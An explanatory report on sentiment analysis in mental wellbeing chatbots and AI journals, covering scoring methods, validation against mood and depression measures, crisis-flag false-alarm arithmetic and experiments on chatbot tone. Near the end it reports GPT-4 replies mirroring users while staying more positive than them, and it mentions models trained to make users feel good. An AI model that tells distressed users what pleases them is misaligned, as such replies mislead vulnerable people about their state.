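# Sentiment analysis in mental wellbeing chatbots: how the feedback works, what it does to users, and the evidence on benefit and harm

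## How a chatbot journal reads an entry and answers it

People write to mental wellbeing chatbots about their moods, worries and daily lives, and the chatbots reply. Many of these programs use sentiment analysis, which estimates how positive or negative a text is, or which emotions it expresses. The resulting sentiment score is a number or label that describes the words, not the writer's state. An app can use the score to shape a reply, choose the next writing prompt, draw a mood chart or raise a crisis flag, which is an automatic warning that the writer may be in danger. Because the reply influences what the person writes next, the app and the user form a feedback loop.

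Journals that respond to entries predate the current chatbots. In *Jo*, Li, Halevy and colleagues (2019) described a phone journal that sorted short entries into positive and negative ones and suggested activities to match. Chatbots can now use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text, to both rate an entry and write the answer to it.

### Journals, purpose-built chatbots and general chatbots

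In Rosebud, an AI journal, the user writes a diary entry, the app responds to it, and a weekly report lists recurring themes and mood trends. Rosebud's co-founder Bader (2026) compared six such products in *The 6 Best AI Journaling Apps for Mental Wellness (2026)* and ranked Rosebud first, declaring a financial interest. Bader reports that the AI draws on past entries in five of the six. Apple Health's "State of Mind" feature, an older kind of mood logger that *AnnoSense* (2025) lists alongside the AI journal Mindsera, asks users to pick their mood from a menu, so no software has to infer it from their writing.

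Purpose-built wellbeing chatbots follow a therapeutic method. In Switzerland, Kamber, Brogna and colleagues built Mind Companion, a talking avatar on a phone (*Mind Companion*, 2026). It follows acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful thoughts and still act on what they value. Its designers intend it for use under a clinician's supervision.

ChatGPT belongs to neither group, but people talk to it about their troubles. To study such use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used an LLM to answer set questions about users' messages, such as whether the user was sharing personal problems or expressing trust in the chatbot's support. The groups are not sharply separated, and Bader concedes that ChatGPT, with its memory features, can also serve as a conversational journal.

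### The path of one entry

A user might write, "Dinner with my sister was great, but afterwards I sat in the car for an hour and couldn't go in. I'll be okay." This entry is invented, but the steps it would go through come from real designs.

First, the user submits the text. In Mindsera, the user presses a button to finish the entry, and the analysis then takes 15 to 30 seconds. In a chat, sending a message submits it. Mind Companion's users speak, and software turns the speech into text before scoring it, so the score does not reflect a shaking voice or a long pause.

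The system then scores the entry, usually alongside a safety check. ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a collection of project proposals from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a proposed student journal that stores each entry, identifies its emotional themes and, if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, alerts campus counsellors or emergency contacts under rules the student has consented to. The proposal sets targets of above 85% for accuracy and below 5% for false alarms. In a crisis, Mind Companion ends the conversation, displays emergency numbers and stays locked until a clinician has reviewed the case. Rosebud instead validates the user's experience and then suggests professional help, according to an April 2025 report by KQED, a Californian public broadcaster.

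The app then combines the new score with stored history. Kamber and colleagues give the arithmetic. Mind Companion keeps three estimates of the user's mood, each a list of six numbers between 0 and 1 for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The instant estimate covers the latest message only. The other two follow these rules:

- new session estimate = 0.6 × instant estimate + 0.4 × old session estimate
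- new long-term estimate, at the end of a session = 0.4 × session estimate + 0.6 × old long-term estimate

Each session starts from the long-term estimate. If a user with a long-term sadness of 0.2 says "Nobody cares about me", which the designers assign a sadness of 0.6, session sadness rises to 0.44. If the conversation stopped there, long-term sadness would rise to about 0.30. With these weights, the last two messages make up 84% of the session estimate, and a despairing remark followed by three cheerful ones counts for less than 4%. The LLM also receives the full transcript of the session, which includes the despairing remark.

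Next, software turns the scores and history into written instructions for the LLM. *PromptSense* (Lee, Zhou and Sun, 2026) includes two versions of these instructions. The first converts probabilities into words, so that anything above 0.8 becomes "very high". It describes the user as feeling very high levels of nervousness, with low valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and high arousal (how intense it is), and asks the LLM to reply as a compassionate psychologist in at most five sentences. The second passes on the raw numbers. One published example lists the user's mental state as 78.45% "self.offmychest", which is the label of a Reddit forum in the training data and gives the LLM little information about the user's state of mind.

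The LLM writes its reply from these instructions and the user's words. To keep the conversation fluent, Mind Companion scores each message while composing the reply to it, so the emotion scores for one message affect only the reply to the next message.

Some of the output appears later. Mindsera charts emotions over any period the user selects and links each emotion to the entries behind it. A chatbot can also use the user's history to ask a new question. *Contextual AI Journaling* (Nepal, Pillai and colleagues, 2024) describes MindScape, a research app that gives the LLM GPT-4 the user's ranking of four topics (sleep, fitness, social life and digital habits) and phone-sensor data compared with a 30-day average. GPT-4 must not repeat the last two prompts. If the user has been making more calls than usual, the app may ask that evening whether any recent conversation "brought a smile to your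 face".

### Counting words, training a classifier, asking an LLM

The oldest scoring method counts words. LIWC uses a dictionary of about 6,400 words to calculate the percentage of a text's words that fall into each of more than 90 categories. *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives* applied LIWC, among other tools, to adolescents' short written answers. VADER, a free tool designed for social media, gives each emotional word a value, such as 3.1 for "great", 0.9 for "okay" and −2.5 for "horrible". According to VADER's *About the Scoring*, the program adds up these values, adjusted by rules for such things as negation and capital letters, and converts the total *x* to a score between −1 and +1 using the formula *x* / √(*x*² + 15).

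Two words in the invented entry would match VADER's word list. VADER halves the scores of words before a "but" and multiplies the scores of words after it by 1.5, on the theory that the main point follows the "but". This lowers "great" to 1.55 and raises "okay" to 1.35, for a total of 2.9 and a final score of +0.60. The hour in the car doesn't affect the score because its description contains no listed word. In VADER's *Python Code Example*, a similar text, "Today only kinda sux! But I'll get by, lol", scores +0.22. Word scores can also reflect a text's topic instead of its feeling. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) ran VADER on emotional stories written without any emotion words. VADER still scored them differently from neutral stories, but because of words such as "death" and "withdrawal".

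A trained classifier learns from labeled examples. The one in PromptSense has three outputs. The first assigns the entry to one of five mental health categories taken from Reddit forums, the second gives a probability for each of 27 emotions plus neutral, and the third estimates valence and arousal. When no emotion stands out, the LLM is instructed to explore the user's feelings gently. An ambivalent entry can receive two emotion labels, such as joy and sadness, but only one valence score. An entry about a good dinner and a bad hour may therefore score near the middle of the scale, as would one about an uneventful day at work.

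The sentiment a classifier detects depends on its training examples. When Li and colleagues tried Google's general-purpose sentiment scorer on Jo, it labelled "my best friend broke his leg" as positive. They added a classifier trained on 941 positive and 156 negative moments, mostly from their own users, and accuracy on a test set of 100 rose to 92%.

The newest method is to ask an LLM for a rating. Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, gave GPT models nearly the same questions that human raters get, such as how negative or positive a headline is from 1 to 7, and told them to answer with only a number. The method needs no training examples. An LLM can use context, so it could treat the hour in the car as a sign of distress. If asked to score each emotion separately, it might return moderate happiness and moderate sadness.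 A single rating from 1 to 7 would lose that mixture, just as valence does.

The wording of the question also determines what counts as a good entry. *Not All Nudges Land* (2026) used an LLM to rate journal entries for concrete behaviour, depth of planning and emotional engagement, and only entries with a concrete plan could get top marks for planning. The entry about the evening in the car would score badly on planning, however honest it was. These outputs alone don't show how the writer feels, so researchers have to compare them with the writer's own report.

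Not every app computes a separate score before it replies.

| System | How the tone of the text is assessed | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|
| Mindsera | Separate emotion analysis of each finished entry | Emotion labels and trend charts |
| Mind Companion | Separate LLM request, six scores per message | Instructions for the next reply; records for the clinician |
| PromptSense | Trained classifier | Instructions for the reply |
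| Jo | General scorer plus trained classifier | Summaries of positive moments; suggested activities |
| ChatGPT | Within the LLM, as part of producing the reply | The reply itself |

Rosebud includes mood trends in its weekly report, and Mindsera, a competitor with reason to understate Rosebud's features, credits it with "basic mood tagging". This is evidence that Rosebud scores mood to display it to users, but not that the score affects its replies.

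A developer can log and test a separate sentiment score, and a user can dispute it, whereas an LLM that handles tone by itself produces no score to check. It is less clear whether a separate score improves the replies. Lee and colleagues had three other LLMs grade answers to 418 test conversations on a ten-point scale, and adding the sentiment instructions raised the average from 8.73 to about 8.84. The small gain is unsurprising, because the LLM receives the user's own words either way. No human graded the answers. Kamber and colleagues recruited eleven mental health professionals, who preferred Mind Companion's replies to those of human therapists, but the professionals judged isolated written responses and did not check the emotion scores.

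### Where the output becomes input

Within a conversation, the loop takes seconds or minutes. If the reply to the invented entry opens with the pleasant dinner, the user will probably write more about it, whereas opening with the car may lead to a much more negative message. Either way, the app has influenced the text it scores next. A rise in positive words over a conversation may therefore reflect a change of subject as easily as a change of mood.

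Over several days, earlier entries can affect later ones through the app's memory, charts and prompts. Rosebud recalls earlier entries when the user writes something new, and it invites users to ask questions such as whether they have been feeling more confident lately. The answer draws on old entries and may influence the next one. Some direct evidence of this comes from Jo, whose users named the prompt about gratitude as the most influential. People who answered a prompt about friends said they began to pay more attention to time with friends. Such prompts are meant to elicit more constructive content, meaning thoughts, plans or memories that the app treats as helpful. They also make the journal harder to interpret, because an app that asks about gratitude will collect grateful entries.

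The slowest feedback loop runs across model updates. Lee and colleagues retrained one version of their chatbot on ratings from another LLM, which scored the chatbot's answers for empathy, helpfulness, clarity, relevance and safety. A company could use its customers' reactions in the same way, and theorists have studied what happens when models are trained to make users feel good. Bader reports that Rosebud, Reflection and Mindsera promise not to train on entries, and that Day One does so only with permission. A journal's answers can still change when an outside supplier updates its model. Stoic's optional AI, for example, sends entries to suppliers such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the same entry may get a different answer after an update.

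### What researchers have built, and who tried it

*Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of these tools. "Affective personal informatics" means tools people use to track and reflect on their own emotions. The reviewers searched four databases for papers from January 2020 to June 2026, found 2,155 records and kept 45 that reported user tests of a tool built around an LLM. Of these, 25 date from 2025.

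Twenty-seven of the 45 tools accept only text, and most of the others convert speech, images or heart rate into words or labels before the LLM receives them. Thirteen tools support journaling and nine are plain chatbots, while the rest range from therapy-based coaching systems to smart mirrors, robots and virtual reality. Liu and colleagues point out that most of these tools require users to type out reflections, which people in acute distress or burnout have the least energy to do.

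The people who tested these chatbots were mostly young and connected to a university. Seventeen studies recruited adults aged 18 to 25, and another sixteen recruited adults up to 40. Only one study focused on adolescents, and only one, with two participants, focused on people over 60. Twenty-seven studies had 25 or fewer participants, and 32 studied general groups without a clinical condition. Because the review covers only peer-reviewed papers in English, it misses preprints and most commercial apps, so its findings describe research prototypes better than commercial products.

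Thirty-five of the 45 studies used a within-subjects design, which compares the same people before and after using a tool, or with and without it. Before-and-after comparisons can make a tool look more helpful than it is, because people tend to try a wellbeing app when they feel bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway.

### Depression scores and trial designs

Researchers usually measure change with questionnaires. The PHQ-9 asks how often in the past two weeks a person has been bothered by each of nine symptoms of depression, such as low mood, poor sleep or thoughts of self-harm. Each answer scores 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27, and 10 or more is the usual threshold for suspecting depression. The PHQ-8 leaves out the question on self-harm. Nepal and colleagues used the PHQ-8 to exclude students with severe symptoms from their study, because nobody would be screening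 MindScape's prompts for sensitive content. This was sensible, but it meant the study could provide little evidence about the students most at risk.

A randomised trial accounts for natural recovery by randomly assigning people to the app or a comparison group. Both groups should improve equally on their own, so any further difference is likely to come from the app. But that difference also depends on what the comparison group does. In a waitlist trial, the comparison group gets the app only after the study ends. This is cheap and fair to participants, but people on a waitlist know they are getting nothing, and some may put off other steps to feel better while they wait. The app's measured benefit then includes the effects of everything that comes with taking part, such as attention and hope. A stricter trial gives the comparison group something similar to do.

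Li and colleagues chose the tougher kind of comparison for Jo. They assigned 20 of 39 students to use Jo for four weeks, while the others kept notes in a plain app. Jo ran only on iPhones, so every student without one went into the comparison group, and the assignment was not fully random. Eleven students did not complete the final survey. Gratitude rose somewhat more in the Jo group, with a *p* value of .09. This means that if the app had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about 9 of 100 such studies, which misses the usual cut-off of 5 in 100.

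Researchers use an effect size to report how large a benefit is, which a *p* value does not measure. The effect size is often *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. If PHQ-9 scores in a trial have a standard deviation of 5 points, an app group that ends one point below the comparison group has a *d* of 0.2, and one that ends 2.5 points below has a *d* of 0.5. For a single patient, clinicians commonly look for a drop of about five points before they call the improvement meaningful.

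## Validation studies: does the score match how the writer feels?

Researchers validate a sentiment score by comparing it with a measure they trust more. Some use the tone that human readers find in the same text. Others use the writer's mood at the time, the writer's symptoms over several weeks, or a judgement of whether the writer is in immediate danger. These measures can disagree, because a person can write a cheerful message on a bad day, have a bad day without being depressed, or be depressed for years without being in danger. A mood chart drawn from journal entries is accurate only if tone matches mood, and a crisis flag is accurate only if wording indicates danger. Evidence that a program scores tone well is therefore not enough to show that either feature works.

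### The tone of the text

Programs do best at judging tone. For *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024) asked adults, nearly all of them in the UK, nine open questions about the past two weeks. The questions were neutral versions of the nine PHQ-9 items, so the item on feeling down or hopeless became a request to describe one's general mood. Answers averaged 22 to 25 words. Another 470 people rated the answers for positivity and negativity from 0 to 10, and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, received similar instructions. In both samples, of 179 and 288 people, ChatGPT's scores correlated 0.96 with the human ones, where 1 would mean both ranked the writers identically. Scores from LIWC, a word-counting program, correlated 0.75 and 0.71 with the human ones.

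The 0.96 is for an average over nine answers, which removes much of the error in any single rating, but a chatbot often has to score one message. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained classifier on 68 single messages from students in China. The classifier's agreement with the average of two human raters was 0.82, where 1 is perfect, and the raters' agreement with each other was 0.80. The classifier's typical error was about one point out of ten. It agreed with the raters on the direction of change between the first and last messages in 82% of 34 sessions.

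Sentiment measures can miss negative sentences more often than positive ones. In *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes*, Vartiainen, Hull and Nook (2026) tested 13 measures on more than 68,000 labelled sentences from film reviews. Llama, a small LLM, correctly identified 96% of the positive sentences but only 72% of the negative ones. LIWC and VADER each identified 66% of the negative ones. Film reviews differ from diary entries, but the same bias in a wellbeing app would make it score some sad entries too positively.

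### Mood at the moment of writing

The link between tone and mood is much looser. Hur and colleagues had participants rate their happiness 20 times during a gambling game, then used a statistical model to separate each person's baseline mood from their reactions to wins and losses. Baseline mood correlated 0.40 with the tone of the written answers in the first sample and 0.25 in the second, so tone accounted for roughly 16% and 6% of the differences in baseline mood. A close match was unlikely because the written questions covered two weeks and the second group answered them a day after the game.

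Vartiainen and colleagues cite other studies in which correlations between the sentiment of texts and other measures of emotion ranged from 0.07, almost no relationship, to 0.73, a strong one. They also give reasons for the mismatch, such as people describing happy events without feeling happy or writing "sounds good" merely to agree.

Sentiment scores match the average mood of a large group better than the mood of one person. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2022) compared 268,128 mood reports, collected over 20 days from readers of the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, with 452,013 posts in the paper's online forum. The daily share of good moods correlated 0.93 with the daily tone of the forum. In an average of thousands of posts, many individual errors cancel out. The earlier studies that Pellert and colleagues review found only low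 to moderate correlations for individuals, and a journaling app has only one person's entries to work with.

The GenAI-DBT trial of a wellbeing chatbot measured both tone and mood. Ye and colleagues randomly assigned 45 university students to three ways of learning mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a treatment for people who struggle to manage strong emotions. One group got web pages and videos, another got the same material plus a general-purpose chatbot, and the third used GenAI-DBT, a chatbot that led students through a skill, a practice scenario and feedback. Forty-two students completed the 30-day trial. Before and after practising, they picked one of five emojis, which the researchers converted to a mood score from 0 to 10.

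The classifier scored the students' messages over the same range. It estimated how likely each message was to be negative, neutral or positive, and the researchers combined the three probabilities:

score = 0 × P(negative) + 5 × P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

If the classifier gives a message a 60% chance of being negative, 30% of being neutral and 10% of being positive, the score is 0 + 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. A message with a 100% chance of being neutral scores 5, and so does one with equal chances of being negative and positive. Like a valence score, this score doesn't distinguish mixed feelings from neutral ones.

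Between the first and last message of a session, the text score rose by an average of 4.28 points with GenAI-DBT and 1.59 with the general chatbot, a large difference (*d* = 0.99). Mood rose by only 0.61 points with GenAI-DBT, 0.14 with the general chatbot and 0.31 in the web group, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The median change in mood was zero in all three groups.

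The trial was too small to rule out a benefit for mood. The difference between the two chatbots had an effect size of 0.49, and a comparison of 27 students would usually miss a real effect of that size. But a 0.61-point rise in mood poorly explains a 4.28-point rise in tone. The conversation's script may explain it better. GenAI-DBT asks about the user's situation and later has the user apply a skill to it, so a session can easily open with a problem and close with a constructive answer. The general chatbot had no such script, and its conversations were shorter, with a median of three user messages against seven. A developer who judged the two chatbots by the tone of their users' messages would have concluded that one was clearly better, but the users' own mood reports didn't establish that.

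*Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companion chatbots, measured emotions only with emojis and questionnaires. It argues that text expresses emotional states too weakly for automatic classifiers to follow them closely over time.

### Symptoms over several weeks

Tone matches depression questionnaires better than momentary mood, at least when people answer questions about their symptoms. In Hur and colleagues' two samples, ChatGPT's ratings correlated at −0.68 and −0.59 with current PHQ-9 scores, so people who wrote more negatively tended to have more symptoms.

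Participants filled in the PHQ-9 again three weeks later. The study's main result is that those who had written more negatively tended to get worse, even after the researchers accounted for initial PHQ-9 score, age, gender and education. Both the human ratings and ChatGPT's ratings predicted this change in both samples, and a rerun with GPT-4 gave the same result. LIWC's word counts did not predict it in either sample, nor did baseline mood.

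ChatGPT's ratings added very little to the prediction of later PHQ-9 scores. The first PHQ-9 score correlated 0.78 and 0.84 with the second in the two samples, which left little for anything else to explain. Hur and colleagues report the ratings' contribution as *f*², the variation a predictor newly explains divided by the variation still unexplained. It was 0.038 in the first sample and 0.018 in the second. A value of 0.02 counts as small. On a rough calculation, the ratings explained an extra 1.4% and 0.5% of the differences in later PHQ-9 scores. Forecasts for individuals, which used the human ratings and initial symptoms, missed by a little over two points on average, a large error given that the changes themselves had a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. Participants had mild symptoms on average, so the result may not hold for people with severe depression.

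Later research with newer models has mostly studied related questions. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (2024), later extended to GPT-5, compares the symptoms that GPT models infer from essays by 955 people with the symptoms those people report. It tests judgments of present depression rather than predictions of who will get worse.

Vartiainen and colleagues come closer, with far more data. They analysed about 760,000 messages from 6,229 clients of Talkspace, an online service where clients and therapists exchange texts. One of the three authors works there. Clients filled in depression and anxiety questionnaires about every three weeks, and the researchers compared the combined score with the average tone of the preceding messages. A single correlation would mix up two questions, so they asked separately whether people who write more negatively than others have more symptoms, and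 whether a given person has more symptoms after writing more negatively than usual.

| Measure | Match with human labels on film reviews (1 is perfect) | Link with symptoms, between people | Link with symptoms, within one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (small language model) | 0.93 | −0.34 | −0.08 |
| Llama (LLM) | 0.85 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| LIWC (word counts) | 0.79 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| VADER (word scores and rules) | 0.78 | −0.40 | −0.09 |
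| Naive Bayes (simple classifier) | 0.70 | −0.26 | 0.01 |

These figures come from the larger of two subsets, with 3,729 clients, and the smaller one gave similar results. DistilBERT's match with human labels is probably too high, because its training data included some of the same film reviews. For the links with symptoms, Vartiainen and colleagues treat 0.1 as a small effect and 0.3 as a medium one. The links across people are mostly small to medium, while those within a person are all below 0.1. A mood chart in a journal shows changes within one person. PsyPost's *language use predicts depression and anxiety severity over time* describes a study that found the same difference. People who used more negative words had more severe symptoms, but changes in their word use did not track changes in their symptoms.

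In the Talkspace data, more negative messages tended to come before worse symptoms, while symptoms rarely predicted later tone. This supports Hur and colleagues. But VADER, which doesn't use an LLM, tracked symptoms slightly better than Llama did, so the failure of word counts in the earlier study may not be general. The comparison is a little uneven because the researchers limited Llama to two labels, positive and negative, which removed differences of degree from its ratings.

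The therapists' tone also tracked the clients' symptoms. Within a given client's therapy, it tracked them more closely than the client's own tone did on most of the 13 measures. Therapists don't share their clients' depression, so the scores must partly reflect what the therapist and client were discussing.

Stallman and Haeffel (2025) got a mostly negative result in *A paper-and-pencil questionnaire outperforms GPT for measuring cognitive vulnerability to depression*. They used data from 930 students who had imagined 12 misfortunes, such as a low exam grade, and written down what would have caused each one. The researchers tried 30 prompts, mainly with GPT-4, to turn this material into a risk score for later depression. Four of the scores predicted symptoms at follow-up after accounting for initial symptoms, and two did so again when the researchers reran the same prompts. With 30 attempts,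 one or two successes would be likely by chance. Each of the two scores added at most 1% to the variation that a standard questionnaire and initial symptoms explained. In a new group, the questionnaire predicted symptoms but neither score did.

The questionnaire had an advantage because it asked students how lasting and far-reaching they thought each cause was. Two students gave nearly the same explanations, such as not working hard enough, but scored 5.04 and 2.46 out of 7 on the questionnaire. The test was hard for any method that judges tone, since every text explained something bad.

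The writing prompt also affects how much a text reveals about the writer's symptoms. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* (2025) collected eight kinds of text from 218 adults with symptoms and found no LIWC feature that tracked depression or anxiety consistently across them. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* (Tuck, Zhu and Thompson, 2026) found signs of depression in the language people used to describe bad memories but not good ones. A depressed user's answers to a gratitude prompt may therefore look like anyone else's.

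Depression can also make language flat instead of negative. *Neutral sentiment on patient's speech can predict the depressive symptom severity transdiagnostically* (2025) reports that patients whose speech was more neutral tended to have slightly worse depression (*r* = 0.16), while positive sentiment had no clear link with severity. An app that treats a neutral score as "fine" could miss such people.

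Programs can come close to clinicians in rating depression symptoms when the text covers each symptom directly. The German model in *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation* (2025) rated individual symptoms with 79% to 88% accuracy. It worked from structured clinical interviews, though, and few diary entries go through the symptoms one by one.

### Asking instead of inferring

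An app can also ask users how they feel. Krishnamurti, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Using natural language from a smartphone pregnancy app to identify maternal depression*, tested what this adds. Their app, which US clinics prescribe during pregnancy, includes a journal and a daily question, "How is your mood today?", with five answer options. Users wrote enough text to analyse in 757 of the 1,274 pregnancies in the study.

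The researchers tried to predict who would report moderate to severe depression symptoms within the next 30 days. They measured success with the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who goes on to have symptoms above a random person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. A model with the text, demographic details and medical history reached 0.72, and adding the users' own mood ratings raised this to 0.84. For a 60-day window, the figures were 0.69 and 0.81.

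Once mood ratings were added to the model, it no longer used the sentiment scores, but it kept other features of the text, such as mentions of mental health. The writing therefore added information to the mood ratings through its topics and word choice, not its tone. The exact figures are uncertain because the test group had 122 people and, if it resembled the whole sample, only about a dozen of them had moderate to severe symptoms.

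Users can skip a mood question or hide how they feel, but answering takes one tap and they choose the answer themselves.

### Sarcasm, dialect, language and culture

There is much less evidence on whose writing the programs misread. Ye and colleagues say their classifier likely misreads irony, ambiguity and culturally specific expressions, but they did not examine these separately in their check on 68 messages. Sarcasm could cause errors because a word counter would count the "great" in "Great, another night without sleep" as positive.

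The best evidence on dialect comes from a study in Austria by Pellert and colleagues. In the Der Standard forum, LIWC's German list of negative words had almost no correlation with daily mood (0.03). On Austrian Twitter, after an adjustment for a one-day lag, the same list had the expected negative correlation with mood (−0.74). The biggest difference in vocabulary between the two sites was the forum's heavier use of Austrian dialect. The researchers suspect that people swear and complain in dialect, which has no standard spelling, so the word list misses it. A neural network trained on German text from the web did better in the forum (−0.57). If the explanation is right, an app that counts words could score a user who complains in dialect as calm.

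Comparing languages is even harder. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, includes a Chinese, a Thai and a Korean study that all used clinical interviews. The three studies had different models and different ways of establishing who was depressed, and the Thai study had only 80 participants, so their accuracy figures can't show whether programs work better in one language than another.

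The larger studies have narrow samples too. At least 97% of the participants in Hur and colleagues' two samples lived in the UK. The researchers found that the age and sex of the human raters didn't affect the prediction, but this checks for differences among readers rather than writers. Of the Talkspace clients, 77% were women, and more than two thirds gave no information about their race.

### Immediate danger

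Crisis flags have the added problem that few entries come from people in danger. Science Media Centre Spain describes a South Korean study in which 1,064 adults completed sentences such as "I am...". LLMs, including GPT-3.5, correctly identified people with depression or suicide risk more than 70% of the time. A counsellor can't work out from such a percentage how many alarms will be real.

Suppose, for illustration, that users write 10,000 entries and that 50 of these come from people at real risk. A crisis flag catches 90% of the 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The 5% is based on ITU's proposed student journal, which aims for a false-positive rate just below that.

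- True alarms: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- False alarms: 0.05 × 9,950 = 497.5, or about 498
- Share of alarms that are right: 45 / (45 + 497.5) = 8.3%

About eleven out of twelve alarms are false, and the system still misses five entries from people at risk. Overall accuracy is misleading because a system that never raised an alarm would classify 99.5% of the entries correctly.

The result depends heavily on how common real risk is and on the false positive rate. Throughout the table, the share of cases caught is fixed at 90%.

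| Entries from people at risk, per 10,000 | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 50 | 5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 50 | 1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |

The third row is close to what Krishnamurti and colleagues saw in their pregnancy app, where about 1% of the depression questionnaires indicated suicidal thoughts. Suicidal thoughts are more common than immediate danger, so a smaller share of alarms would be correct in an app designed to flag only emergencies.

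False alarms also add up for individual users. If each harmless entry has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, someone who writes daily for a month has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm may do little harm if it only displays a helpline number, but it matters more if it involves other people or locks the app, as in the student journal and Mind Companion.

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which 125 adults used a chatbot from Spring Health, the researchers' employer, for two weeks. A classifier, deliberately set to be sensitive, screened their conversations for signs of harm. Ten people (8%) triggered one alert each. A clinician reviewed every flagged conversation within two hours, and none met the criteria for a phone call to check on the person's safety.

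Five of the ten alerts were for possible self-harm. These users had mentioned death in connection with panic attacks or loved ones, or risk factors such as feeling like a burden, but none had expressed suicidal thoughts. Two alerts, for harm to others, came from hypothetical situations or the non-violent behaviour of third parties. The other three, for harm from others, came mainly from ordinary conflicts with other people. Some of the ten were still useful, since a clinician may well want to know that someone feels like a burden.

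The pilot's 8% is a share of users, not a share of alarms like the 8% in the calculation. Participants exchanged a median of 157 messages with the chatbot, which works out to roughly one alert for every 2,000 messages, far fewer than a 5% false-positive rate per message would produce. The pilot can't show how many people in danger the classifier would miss. Graupensperger and colleagues excluded anyone who reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, so there may have been nobody in danger among the participants.

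## Short experiments: how a chatbot's tone changes the user's

Sentiment scores too rough to track one person's mood can still show patterns across hundreds of conversations. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) used them in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* to study how a chatbot and a user affect each other's tone. 334 people talked with GPT-4 about emotional topics, 193 wrote journal entries on the same topics, and everyone reported how happy they felt afterwards.

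### Talking to a chatbot compared with journaling

Both groups used the same twelve topics, which ranged from gratitude and a perfect day to guilt, depression and hurt feelings. Journal writers spent about a minute on each topic. Chatbot users had three conversations of about five minutes each, on topics the researchers picked at random. After each entry or conversation, participants rated their current happiness from 0 to 100.

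The researchers call GPT-4 a general-purpose chatbot, but they instructed it to be "empathic and therapeutic" and to help users explore their emotions. This made it more like a purpose-built wellbeing app than ChatGPT as most people use it.

People were happier after the chatbot than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics. The overall difference works out to a moderate effect size of about 0.53, but the difference depended heavily on the topic. Heffner and colleagues ranked the topics by how happy journal writers felt after them, from gratitude at the top to hurt feelings at the bottom. After adjustment for age, sex, education and depression symptoms, happiness fell with each step down the ranking by 2.6 points for journal writers and 0.9 for chatbot users. By these figures, the two groups were equally happy on gratitude, but chatbot users were about 18 points happier on hurt feelings.

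The chatbot's replies may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers collected the chatbot users and the journal writers as separate samples. They randomised the topics and their order, but not who talked to the chatbot and who kept a journal. The journal writers were 62% women, with an average age of 37, while the chatbot users were 43% women, with an average age of 45. Adjusting for age and sex doesn't remove differences that nobody measured, such as an interest in chatbots.

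The researchers also excluded 13% of the chatbot group but only 3.5% of the journal group. The chatbot exclusions included people who didn't finish all three conversations. If those people disliked the conversations, the remaining users would look happier than typical users. The reported statistics suggest that the main comparison used about 208 chatbot users instead of 334, probably because two of the chatbot's fourteen topics had no journal equivalent. A random set of three topics has only about a 60% chance of avoiding both.

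Another problem is that journal writers rated their happiness about a minute after starting to recall a painful event, while chatbot users rated theirs after about five minutes. Some of the pain may fade in those extra minutes regardless of what the chatbot writes. The two groups spent a similar amount of time writing in total, but not on each topic.

Heffner and colleagues checked whether chatbot users approached the task differently from the start. The users' first messages, written before they saw any reply, resembled the journal entries in length, tone and content, so the groups seem to have started in much the same way. But the researchers asked about momentary happiness only after each entry or conversation, so the study can't show how much any person's happiness changed or how long the benefit lasted. The data date from December 2023 and January 2024, and newer models may write quite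 differently.

Other comparisons are less favourable to chatbots. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* reports that self-esteem fell after repeated friendly chats with an AI and rose after journaling. That analysis was exploratory, and the two groups didn't differ on the other emotional outcomes. *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which venting to a chatbot reduced anger and frustration but not loneliness.

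### Mirroring and positivity bias

Heffner and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-4 rate the tone of each side of a conversation from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot's tone followed the user's roughly like this:

chatbot's tone = 3.90 + 0.59 × user's tone

The 0.59 measures mirroring, the chatbot's tendency to match the user's tone. When one user wrote a point more positively than another, the chatbot's replies were about 0.6 points more positive. The formula also shows the positivity bias, the chatbot's tendency to stay more positive than the user, which was larger for more negative users. A user with a tone of 2 would get replies of about 5.1, roughly three points more positive, while a user with a tone of 8 would get replies of about 8.6, only about 0.6 points more positive.

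Some of this match comes from the shared subject, but the researchers also found mirroring within every topic. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found mirroring in dialogues between people and companion chatbots. When an emotion rose in the user's message, it tended to rise in the chatbot's reply by 9% to 33% as much.

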